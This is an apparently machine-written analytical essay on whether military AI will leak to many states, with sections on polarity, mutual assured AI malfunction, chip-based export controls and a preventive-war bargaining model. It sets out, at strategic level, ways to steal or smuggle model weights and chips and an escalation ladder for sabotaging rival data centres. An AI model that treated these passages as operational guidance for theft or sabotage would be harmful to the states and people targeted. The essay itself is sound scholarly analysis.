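# The spread of AI-enabled military capability to many states and its effect on the international order

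## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, pick out targets in video, plan operations and find flaws in an enemy's software. AI-enabled military capability means military power that depends on AI in any of these ways. Much of it relies on things that civilians also make and buy, such as software, commercial computer chips, cameras and published research. A government that wants a drone able to find its own target can buy most of the parts from ordinary suppliers and download much of the software, whereas a nuclear weapon requires ores, centrifuges and a large state programme.

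Because of this difference, some analysts expect AI-enabled weapons to proliferate, or spread to states that did not have them, until no country can dominate the rest through AI. They also expect the resulting world to be dangerous, with automated weapons held by many states, some of them small and some authoritarian. Many others disagree. Some think whichever country gets furthest ahead in AI will win, and others think AI will mainly strengthen the two countries already in the lead, the United States and China.

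### The two steps of the argument

Vladimir Putin gave the winner-takes-all view its best-known form in September 2017, when he said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The argument against that view turns on leakage, meaning any route by which a capability leaves its developer's control. It has two steps:

1. AI capability leaks, so no state can keep a monopoly of its military use.
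2. Wide possession of that capability, especially by small or authoritarian states, makes the international system multipolar (a system with several great powers) and unstable.

A very short early version of the claim appeared in July 2015 in an open letter by AI and robotics researchers, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a reference to the cheap Soviet rifle used in wars around the world. They reasoned that because such weapons need no rare materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and dictators and terrorists would eventually get them.

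*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) develops the same idea at length. Civilian laboratories and firms do much of the relevant research, so governments have few points at which they can stop the technology. Second- and third-tier states could build crude autonomous weapons from products already on the market, and would find this easier than the leading militaries do if they cared less about reliability or the laws of war. Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race to follow, which would increase the danger that crises escalate.

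The claim singles out small and authoritarian states. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), which also set out the case that commercial AI would narrow the gaps between militaries, gives a reason for each. Rich countries with few people can replace recruits with machines, and autocrats who distrust their own population can rely less on soldiers.

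Each step relies on a further assumption. Leakage prevents dominance only if the leaked capability reaches other states soon enough and they can use it. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, accepts that the components of AI weapons are widely available, easy to hide and probably beyond control, but still holds that AI "strongly favors major powers over smaller rivals". These positions are consistent, because many countries can own a weapon while one or two own far more of it, and better versions.

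The other jump is from many states having the capability to a multipolar world, and from a multipolar world to instability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, treats the spread of AI development to more countries and a more multipolar world as separate changes. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) distinguishes the steps less sharply, and lists greater instability among the risks of a "more securitized and multipolar AI market". Spread, multipolarity and instability need not occur together. AI might spread everywhere and leave the world peaceful, or one state might dominate while lesser powers fight each other with cheap drones.

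### Three layers of capability

"Having military AI" can have at least three meanings, and a state needs very different things for each. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) divides military AI along similar lines, into drones, command and control, and cyber offence.

The most familiar kind of AI-enabled military capability is autonomy in cheap weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might launch a small attack drone towards a road. If jamming cuts its radio link, a chip on board compares what the camera sees with images of military trucks, chooses a truck and steers the drone into it. The aircraft itself may not be new. Horowitz points out that an autonomous version of the Reaper, a large American drone controlled by a distant pilot, would look identical from outside because the difference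 is software.

AI used for targeting and planning is separate from the weapon. Project Maven, a US military programme, set out to automate the analysis of drone video, which analysts otherwise spend long hours watching. More ambitious systems combine data from many sources, propose targets and recommend which unit should strike them. A human officer may still make every decision, so a military can depend heavily on AI without owning any autonomous weapons.

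The remaining layer is the military use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A cyber unit might give one the code that runs an enemy's power grid and ask it to find a flaw and write an attack that exploits that flaw. Weapons engineers can use the same model to design a missile or its guidance software.

| Layer | Chips | Data | Engineers | Factories | Trained forces |
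|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy in cheap weapons | A small commercial chip in each weapon | Images of likely targets | A modest team that adapts existing software | Essential, because forces use the weapons up in large numbers | Launch crews and repairers |
| Targeting and planning | Servers or a data centre | The state's own feeds from satellites, drones and past fighting | People who can connect many military systems | Needed for sensors and communications | Officers who know when to distrust the output |
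| Frontier models for weapons design and cyberattack | Huge clusters to train a model, far fewer to run it | Vast general collections and specialist technical material | Scarce experts to train a model, fewer to use it | None for cyberattack; test sites and production lines for new weapons | Cyber operators, or units able to use the new weapon |

Some of these inputs spread more easily than others. Target-recognition software can be sent to another country in minutes, but a factory that makes thousands of drones a month can't be, and a state without one will run out of weapons early in a war. Targeting systems also need data that nobody posts online. Ferguson considers access to training data one of the main determinants of military power in an age of AI and drones, and thinks China is badly short of it, largely because China has not fought a war since 1979.

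Most countries cannot train a frontier model, but a trained model is a file, and running it takes much less computing power than training it. If the file is leaked or stolen, a capable cyber unit could benefit within days. A weapons programme would benefit more slowly, because people still have to build and test what the model designs.

All of this depends on adoption capacity, Horowitz's term for the money and organisational ability a state needs to turn a technology into military power. Armies have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and sometimes demote officers whose skills the machine replaces. Leakage provides very little of this capacity, so there is no good reason to assume that the three layers will spread at the same speed, or that a state with the cheapest layer will acquire the others.

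### How the capability leaks

Eight routes matter most:

- Researchers publish papers and code that explain how a method works.
- Companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.
- Governments and arms firms sell finished weapons and targeting systems abroad.
- Foreign customers buy commercial access to a model, or to the computers that run it, over the internet.
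- Competitors practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Spies and hackers steal model parameters, source code or designs.
- Smugglers carry chips and components past export controls.
- Engineers and scientists move to new employers or countries and take their know-how with them.

The routes differ in how much control the supplier keeps. A company can close a foreign customer's account, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Arms sales fall in between, since the buyer owns the weapon but may still need the seller's spare parts and software updates. A state that gets its AI through sales and rented access therefore has a capability that someone else can reduce or withdraw, which a simple count of "states with AI weapons" would not show.

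How fast AI-enabled military capability spreads matters as much as how far it spreads. The capability lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and researchers have tried to measure it for AI models. Leakage shortens the lag but doesn't remove it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The argument's first step holds only if the lag is short compared with the time the leader needs to turn better AI into a military advantage that followers cannot undo. A one-year lag might be harmless if armies take five years to absorb anything new, but it might let the leader gain that lasting advantage if AI progress were fast enough and the leader acted on it at once.

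### Polarity and stability

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. Scholars agree on this definition but on few other points about polarity, according to *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*. They disagree about how strong a state must be to count. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth reserve "multipolar" for a system with three or more "roughly matched" states at the top. In *The Long Unipolar Moment*, an exchange in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Shifrinson (2023) objected that great powers have never been equals. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all far weaker than the strongest state of their day, yet historians count them as poles. For Shifrinson, a pole needs only enough strength to affect the calculations of the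 other leading states and to make a good showing against them in war.

The looser standard can still produce a short list. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024) also rejects the demand for parity but finds only two great powers, the United States and China, with Russia and India below the threshold.

By any of these definitions, a stock of autonomous drones is not enough to make a country a great power. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, did not treat even nuclear weapons as enough. He listed eight nuclear-armed states besides the United States, including North Korea and Pakistan, and credited each with the ability to deter any attacker. He still classed the system as unipolar because none of the eight could project military power around the world as the United States could.

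"Stability" is more ambiguous, because writers use it to mean at least three things: few wars, low pressure to strike first in a crisis, or a lasting distribution of power. Anyone who says that the spread of AI weapons will be destabilising should say which kind of stability they mean.

The crisis sense of stability comes from nuclear strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack can be a reason to attack. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, accordingly calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that the idea applies beyond nuclear weapons and states explicitly that this kind of stability does not rule out war. Two states may feel no pressure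 to shoot first and still choose to go to war over something they both want.

Scholars have used the other two senses, durability and peace, inconsistently. The polarity theorist Kenneth Waltz defined stability in 1964 as durability together with peaceful adjustment, dropped peace from the definition in 1979, and said in 1993 that combining the two had been a mistake. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) combined them again, while Monteiro abandoned the term.

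The period after the Cold War shows why the distinction matters. By Monteiro's count, the United States remained the only great power for more than two decades after 1989 and was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years. The system was stable if stability means a lasting distribution of power, but not if it means that the leading state seldom fights. Less stability in one sense can even mean more in another. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) argues that when nuclear-armed rivals have an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war between them becomes much less likely.

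Multipolarity and instability are separate claims, so each needs its own support. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to diminish as the world moved from two poles towards many. A reader who agrees with them could accept everything the pessimists say about leakage and still regard a multipolar result as good news.

### Four possible outcomes

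One possibility is a single AI superpower, a state whose lead in AI gives it military dominance over all others. In the usual account, AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows into a massive one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this feedback loop and warns that rivals who see it coming might use force to interrupt it. That would be preventive war, a war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

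Ferguson expects the United States and China to be the two dominant powers, with decisive advantages in AI. Second-tier powers would acquire significant drone forces but would be unable to challenge either of them. Capability would still leak to other states, but not enough to change which powers dominate.

In a tiered order, many states have AI-enabled weapons but depend on a few suppliers for chips, drone parts, cloud computing or the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes frontier AI as a source of coercive power that rests on "a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them". *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the same dependence for cheaper weapons, since many states rely on Chinese manufacturers for key drone components. The suppliers need not be great powers; Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

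The two-step argument predicts broad multipolarity, in which at least three great powers, and perhaps many more, can each field AI-enabled forces that the others must take seriously, and none relies on a rival's permission. This might look much like the tiered order, because many states could display similar drones in either case. The difference lies in what would happen a year after foreign suppliers stopped delivering.

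The three layers may not spread to the same states. Cheap autonomous weapons could spread to a hundred countries while frontier models remained in only two, and the effect on the international order would then depend on which layer determines who wins wars.

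## Whether leaks would prevent a single AI superpower

### The comparison with electricity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz made an early and detailed case that a military lead in AI would be hard to keep. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, "enabling" technologies that have no single purpose and improve many other products.

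Horowitz's argument rests mainly on commercial incentives. When a technology has only military customers, few organisations work on it and governments keep the results secret, which helps to explain why other countries have found American stealth aircraft so hard to copy. Competitors abroad are quick to copy a technology that ordinary companies can make money from. Nineteenth-century armies used railways to mass troops faster than ever before, but merchants wanted railways too, so dense networks soon covered much of the world and no army kept an advantage in them for long.

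Horowitz thought AI would spread more like railways than like stealth technology. Google had publicly released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, in 2015, and many researchers published their methods as a matter of principle. His later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, added that even when a success is kept secret, rivals who learn that the task is possible know it is worth attempting. He expected first movers to gain little from most uses of AI. Armies with equally good software might then compete on numbers again.

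The Chinese start-up DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 fitted this account. According to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, most analysts had thought China was several years behind and had expected the American lead to become a decisive military advantage. The release showed that China had narrowed the gap in AI, but because R1 was a general-purpose model, it gave little evidence about the gap between the two countries' armed forces.

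Horowitz also described conditions under which the comparison would fail. If training the best algorithms cost more than companies in most countries could afford, capability would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the strongest states would benefit most. Frontier models already cost that much to train. Some military software, such as a program that coordinates aircraft, ships and missiles in battle while an enemy tries to deceive it, also has no civilian counterpart, so the research would be secret and a lead in it could last.

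The argument also covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. Horowitz set general AI aside in 2018 partly because experts disagreed about whether it was near or centuries away, and he thought it unlikely that one country could get far enough ahead to lock in its position. The later essay expresses less confidence about this, stating that an algorithm able to work in many fields and write other algorithms would give its owner "a substantial advantage". The electricity comparison therefore gives good support to the view that cheap autonomous weapons will spread, but only weak support to the same view about frontier models.

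### What an army has to pay for and change

In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country could obtain railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) attributes such differences to adoption capacity. The theory uses an innovation's financial intensity and the amount of organisational change it requires to predict how many states will adopt it and which ones will gain from it. Financial intensity is what a state must spend to buy or build the innovation, and it is lower when the innovation relies on commercial products.

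The first three rows below are cases from *The Diffusion of Military Power*, as described in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book. The other rows apply the book's theory to AI.

| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Result or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Few adopters, and a wider gap between major powers and the rest |
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies gave up, sided with the United States or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles |
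| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |
| Cheap drones with on-board AI, added to existing units | Low | Low | Many adopters, and little lasting advantage for any of them |
| Drone swarms in place of crewed aircraft | Moderate | High | Gains for forces that have invested little in crewed aircraft |
| AI command system for a whole force | High | High | Few adopters, and a long lead for the first to succeed |

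Cheap drones appear twice because the organisational burden depends on how an army uses them. Giving an infantry company a few drones that can steer themselves through jamming requires little reorganisation, but replacing fighter squadrons with swarms, in which one operator oversees many aircraft, threatens the pilots who run most air forces. Horowitz thought he already saw resistance to this kind of change in the United States. The US Navy had flown the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier, but instead of buying an armed successor, it chose to buy a drone to refuel crewed jets.

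An AI command system is harder still. The state has to connect sensors and weapons that different services bought at different times, pay for research that no company will do for it, and promote officers who understand both combat and algorithms. Carrier warfare is the nearest precedent, and the Soviet Union worked on it for decades without success.

The theory also implies that a leader can lose its position without a leak. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and used carriers mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and overtook Britain. A state with the best AI could make the same mistake, so leading in AI research may not be enough to make it an AI superpower.

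This approach explains the past more easily than it predicts the future. Horowitz concedes a similar point about military culture, that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried.

### Why stolen designs may not be enough

An army that wants a foreign weapon has to buy it or get a copy built. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying has become much harder over the past century, even for a state that has stolen the plans. They compare two attempts by rising powers to match the best weapon of the day.

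In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany had been building warships for only slightly more than a decade, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit their targets with 2.45% of their shells and the Germans with 2.3%.

China's attempt to match the F-22, a stealth fighter that entered American service in 2005, had far more outside help but went worse. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. From 2010 to 2015, it spent about $22 billion on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered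 service in 2017 with underpowered engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily than the F-22's. Gilli and Gilli judged that China had still not closed the gap after more than twenty years.

They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-35, a newer American fighter, runs on 5.6 million lines of code. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis gave 5.9 defects per thousand lines as an example of a fairly low error rate. At that rate, the F-35's software would start with about 33,000 defects. Engineers learn to find and fix such faults through years of testing, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down. The United States itself needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records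 existed and most of the people who had made it were gone.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects to this comparison on the grounds that the *Dreadnought* mostly recombined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. A fairer modern equivalent would be precision-guided munitions, which also combine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. Horowitz's book offers another explanation for Germany's success, which is that a new naval power had no large, outdated fleet to abandon. The contrast between 1906 and 2017 may therefore have more to do with the kind of weapon and the state copying it than with the century.

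AI models also differ from fighters because a thief who has the file can run it at once, without building anything. A lack of tacit knowledge becomes a barrier again when the thief tries to train a better model or fit the stolen one into a missile or a command network. Gilli and Gilli expected this kind of integration to require huge investment and much trial and error.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli have a poor record of judging simpler weapons. In a published interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away" because drones were easy to counter and harder to develop than people assumed. The war in Ukraine has since made that judgement look badly wrong for small, cheap drones.

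Gady also suggested to Gilli that a state may not need to copy the leader's best weapons. A long-range anti-ship missile costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Gilli accepted the objection as valid but pointed out that China is building carriers as well as missiles. His reply has some merit for a state that wants to control the seas. But a state that only wants to avoid being dominated can settle for missiles, and cheap AI-guided weapons might serve the same purpose.

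### Who gains when everyone has the technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding accepts that general-purpose technologies spread but doubts that they make countries equal. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that puts such a technology to use across its whole economy gains the most, even if another country invented it or leads in the most glamorous industry.

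Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing through far more industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be overtaking the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and Japan never caught up. Ding argues that the deciding factor is often a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a general technology to local uses, which a few brilliant laboratories cannot replace.

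A paper published by OpenAI similarly argues that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Its examples include the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude that first served commercial shipping and later let European navies reach states they had never threatened before.

On this view, leakage matters less than both sides of the argument assume. A leak can end an inventor's monopoly, but it does not supply the receiving country with engineers, reliable electricity or firms that can use the technology. Large, well-educated economies would get most of the benefit even if small states had the models. The advantage would also build over decades, giving rivals time to respond and making a sudden victory by one country unlikely.

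Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install and adapt. AI may be different if it can do some of that work itself, by writing the software that connects it to a factory or a radar network. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, and a shortage of engineers would be less of a handicap. Faster adoption would also leave rivals less time to respond.

### AI that speeds up AI research

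The strongest objection to the idea that leaks prevent dominance is that AI may take over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe how this could happen. In their scenario, a developer builds an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. The copies design a better AI, which takes over the research and designs the next. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

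Hendrycks and his co-authors think the state in charge of such a process might gain a "strategic monopoly", in which it could overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might learn to track their submarines, locate their mobile missile launchers or shoot down their missiles. They also describe a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue others even if their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once.

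These are possibilities, not forecasts. Fully autonomous AI research does not yet exist, so the tenfold figure is an assumption. Research also needs chips for experiments. Factories and test ranges would still limit how fast new weapons appeared.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a given time lag produces. If the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and the follower stays *L* months behind, the leader's capability doubles *L/d* times during that lag, so the leader is always ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

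| Time the leader needs to double its capability | Lead with a 3-month lag | Lead with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

A short lag does not necessarily mean rough equality, because the gap also depends on how fast capability grows. For illustration, a leader three months ahead has 1.4 times the follower's capability if capability doubles twice a year, and eight times if it doubles every month. If growth sped up from the first rate to the second, an observer who tracked only the lag would miss the leader's growing advantage.

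Leaks still matter because they limit how far the follower lags. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader whose doubling time suddenly falls from six months to one. If leaks keep the follower exactly three months behind, the leader's advantage rises to eightfold and stays there. If the leaks stop and the follower has to continue at the old pace, the advantage reaches about 45-fold after six months and keeps growing. Leaks can therefore limit the leader's advantage, though possibly only at a high level.

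The lag can also understate the leader's advantage. If two states have the same model but one has ten times as many chips to run it on, that state can use ten times as many AI agents to find flaws in enemy software or design weapons.

However, none of these multiples measures military advantage, and the formula does not define "capability." If it means the computing power used in training, an eightfold lead may be modest. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that models' scores on standard tests closely follow training compute, and plots this on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase in compute, so an eightfold lead is less than one step.

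Military results also depend on thresholds. A model that finds one more flaw than its rival may give access to an enemy's air-defence network, or may achieve nothing because the enemy has already disconnected the network. If a drone already recognises trucks 99% of the time, software twice as good cannot double the number it hits. A nuclear-armed state can threaten terrible damage even if its AI is several generations old. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a far larger lead than eight to one, and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

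### Sabotage as a substitute for leaks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would prevent a monopoly by force or the threat of it, so their argument does not rely on leaks. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, should expect its rivals to disable the project. They would start with espionage and might then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or bribed employees to spoil a training run so that the model comes out worse than expected. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The leader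 could not easily avoid this by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies and saboteurs could still get in.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this situation already exists and that governments should make it safer. They suggest that governments agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs a chatbot.

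The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a government would have to guess when a rival's AI project was about to become decisive, whereas it knows when a nuclear missile has hit it. The same data centre can serve ordinary customers and train the next model, and satellites cannot detect a breakthrough in algorithms. Inspections would help, but a state seeking a monopoly has little reason to allow them.

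Sabotage is also a much smaller punishment than a nuclear exchange. A nuclear exchange would destroy a country, while sabotage might end a training run, which the developer could restart from a saved copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a model for covert sabotage, but Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards. A leading state that expects a delay of a few months may decide that AI dominance is worth the risk.

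Missiles would do more lasting damage than cyberattacks, but a preventive strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence exists to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that cyberattacks would probably be enough. That may not stay true, because the state with the best AI could use it to find and fix the weaknesses in its own systems first. They note that frequently updated software is harder to attack than neglected infrastructure, and a leading AI company is more likely to run frequently updated software. The threat of sabotage might therefore fade just as the leader neared a monopoly.

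Even if MAIM works, it is weak evidence that leaks would produce many AI powers. Only a few states could penetrate or destroy a superpower's data centres. The strategy also includes tight security around model parameters and close tracking of AI chips, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. The likely outcome is a standoff between the United States and China, with perhaps one or two other states able to interfere.

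### Weapons that depend on someone else

If a foreign supplier cuts off a state that owns AI-enabled weapons, the state may lose capability immediately or only later, depending on what the supplier withholds. A targeting system that runs on a foreign company's cloud servers fails as soon as the company closes the account. Within weeks, the state urgently needs software updates if the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. It can keep using imported munitions until its stockpile runs out, which may not take long in a heavy war.

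Great powers can also depend on foreign suppliers. Gilli and Gilli note that three of the four J-20 stealth fighters that performed at China's main air show in 2018 had Russian engines.

Chips are currently a slower form of leverage, because a processor that a country has already bought usually keeps working for years. New designs could change that. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes updating the basic software on AI chips so that each one can estimate its location by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if it has crossed a forbidden border. The stated purpose is to stop smuggling, but a government with that power over exported chips could also use it against a customer whose war it disliked.

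*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips with an extra processor that enforces agreed rules. It warns that a bloc of countries that designed the processor could hide flaws in its licensing mechanism and use them to restrict another bloc's chips. One remedy it considers is to fit each chip with two such processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if the processors disagree. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the chip only if they believed the two blocs were not working together.

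Supplier leverage could make one state an AI superpower only if it alone could provide something essential. Advanced chips come closest, but American firms design most of them, a Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest patterns, and Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. The United States therefore needs its allies' cooperation to cut off a large buyer. This leverage also tends to shrink with use, because a government that has lost its supply once has a strong reason to pay for a less capable alternative that no one can cut off.

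## Whether a world of many AI-armed states would be unstable

If many states acquired AI-enabled military capability, the danger would depend partly on how many great powers the world can safely have, which political scientists have disputed since the 1960s. It would also depend on how fast the weapons spread, how much they favour attackers and who controls them.

### Two powers, many powers or one

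In 1964 Waltz defended bipolarity, using the Cold War as his example. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* identifies two restraints in Waltz's account. Each superpower could have absorbed a nuclear attack and still retaliated, so neither dared to attack the other. Each was also strong enough to control its allies, as the United States showed in 1956 when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal.

When several powers have similar strength, each depends more on its allies and has less control over them. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and had only one ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, so it promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary did about Serbia. A local dispute then drew in most of the continent.

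Deutsch and Singer expected more powers to mean less war. In a world of many powers, a state's opponent on one issue is often its ally on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Each state also has to divide its attention among more rivals. But the number of possible wars grows quickly, because *N* states form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs.

| States | Pairs that could fight | Attention each state can give each of the others, if it divides it equally | Ways to divide all the states into two camps |
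|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 15 |
| 20 | 190 | About 5% | 524,287 |

Deutsch and Singer still expected calm because they thought a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two drift towards war. If that minimum were 20%, no pair would reach it in a world of twenty states that each divided their attention equally among the others. Their conclusion depends on this threshold. If the risk of war between two states instead fell in proportion to the attention they gave each other, then as the number of states rose, each state's total risk would stay the same and the world would have more wars.

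States do not divide their attention equally among rivals. India and Pakistan, for example, would still watch each other closely in a world of fifty powers. AI may also weaken the argument that states watch each rival less closely as the number of powers grows, since software that analyzes satellite images and intercepted messages makes it easier to watch many rivals at once.

Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. Waltz (2000) later argued that competition among many powers is more complicated because states are less certain of one another's strength. Leaders also have to guess who would join which side, and the last column of the table roughly shows how hard this becomes.

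Deutsch and Singer hoped that a more multipolar world would allow time to find a safer basis for world order, provided that governments could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons. They thought that even a multipolar system would destroy itself in the long run. Their argument supports having more independent powers, but it offers little reason for optimism if powerful weapons spread to all of them.

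Wohlforth argued in 1999 that unipolarity favors peace because no state can hope to win a war or a long rivalry against one that is far ahead. The contest for world leadership, which caused many earlier wars, therefore disappears, and lesser powers do better by siding with the leader than by opposing it. Ten years later, in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, Wohlforth added that people care about status for its own sake, so a return to several near-equal powers might bring back the danger of great-power war even if no state had become less secure.

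Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that many other wars remain possible. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other, but under unipolarity it has no protector. If it doubts the dominant state's intentions, it may build up its forces, and the dominant state may attack to stop the buildup. If the dominant state withdraws from a region, the stronger countries there may fight each other.

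Monteiro separates states that could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against any attacker from states that could not. If AI capability leaks, cheap AI-enabled weapons might move some countries from the weaker group to the stronger one. Those countries would be safer once they joined the stronger group, but a stronger enemy would have a reason to attack them before they did.

Wayman thinks Waltz and his critics were both partly right, because "bipolarity" can describe either the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances. If two states are much stronger than the rest, Wayman expects wars to stay fairly small. If states gather into two hostile camps, he expects more wars, though his nineteenth-century data do not fit this prediction. The worst combination would be several powers of similar strength in two hostile camps, which is how he classifies Europe in the Second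 World War.

AI could create a dangerous combination, because leaks would make military power more equal while dependence on American or Chinese chips, drone parts and software could pull the recipients into two camps. The number of states with AI weapons would be a poor measure of this danger. It would be more useful to know who supplies them and whether a country that buys from one camp still trades and cooperates with the other.

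### Why the spread of a weapon can cause war before it arrives

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning a disputed territory in a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70% and 90% of the territory would then be better for both than war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

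Fearon gives two reasons why rational leaders might fight rather than settle. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to lie about it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. Preventive war comes from a commitment problem, so it can happen even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

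In a simplified version of Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps it for both. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 once. War now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A.

Now suppose that B is about to acquire AI-guided weapons that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.4. In the second period, A could gain only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 by fighting, so B will offer it no more than that. Today, B can offer at most the entire first-period prize. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to A, so A attacks. B would promise to give A more later, but nobody can make B keep that promise once it is strong.

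If A's chance will fall only to 0.7, A can expect 0.6 in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1.6 to A, so the two can reach a bargain. Further variations of the example are in the table.

| What A expects | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance falls to 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | A attacks |
| Its chance falls to 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Bargain |
| An even chance that B gets the weapon and A's odds fall to 0.4; otherwise they stay at 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | A could go either way |
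| Its chance falls to 0.4, but war costs A 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Bargain |
| Its chance falls to 0.7 and stays there, with ten periods at stake | 7.9 | 7.2 | A attacks |

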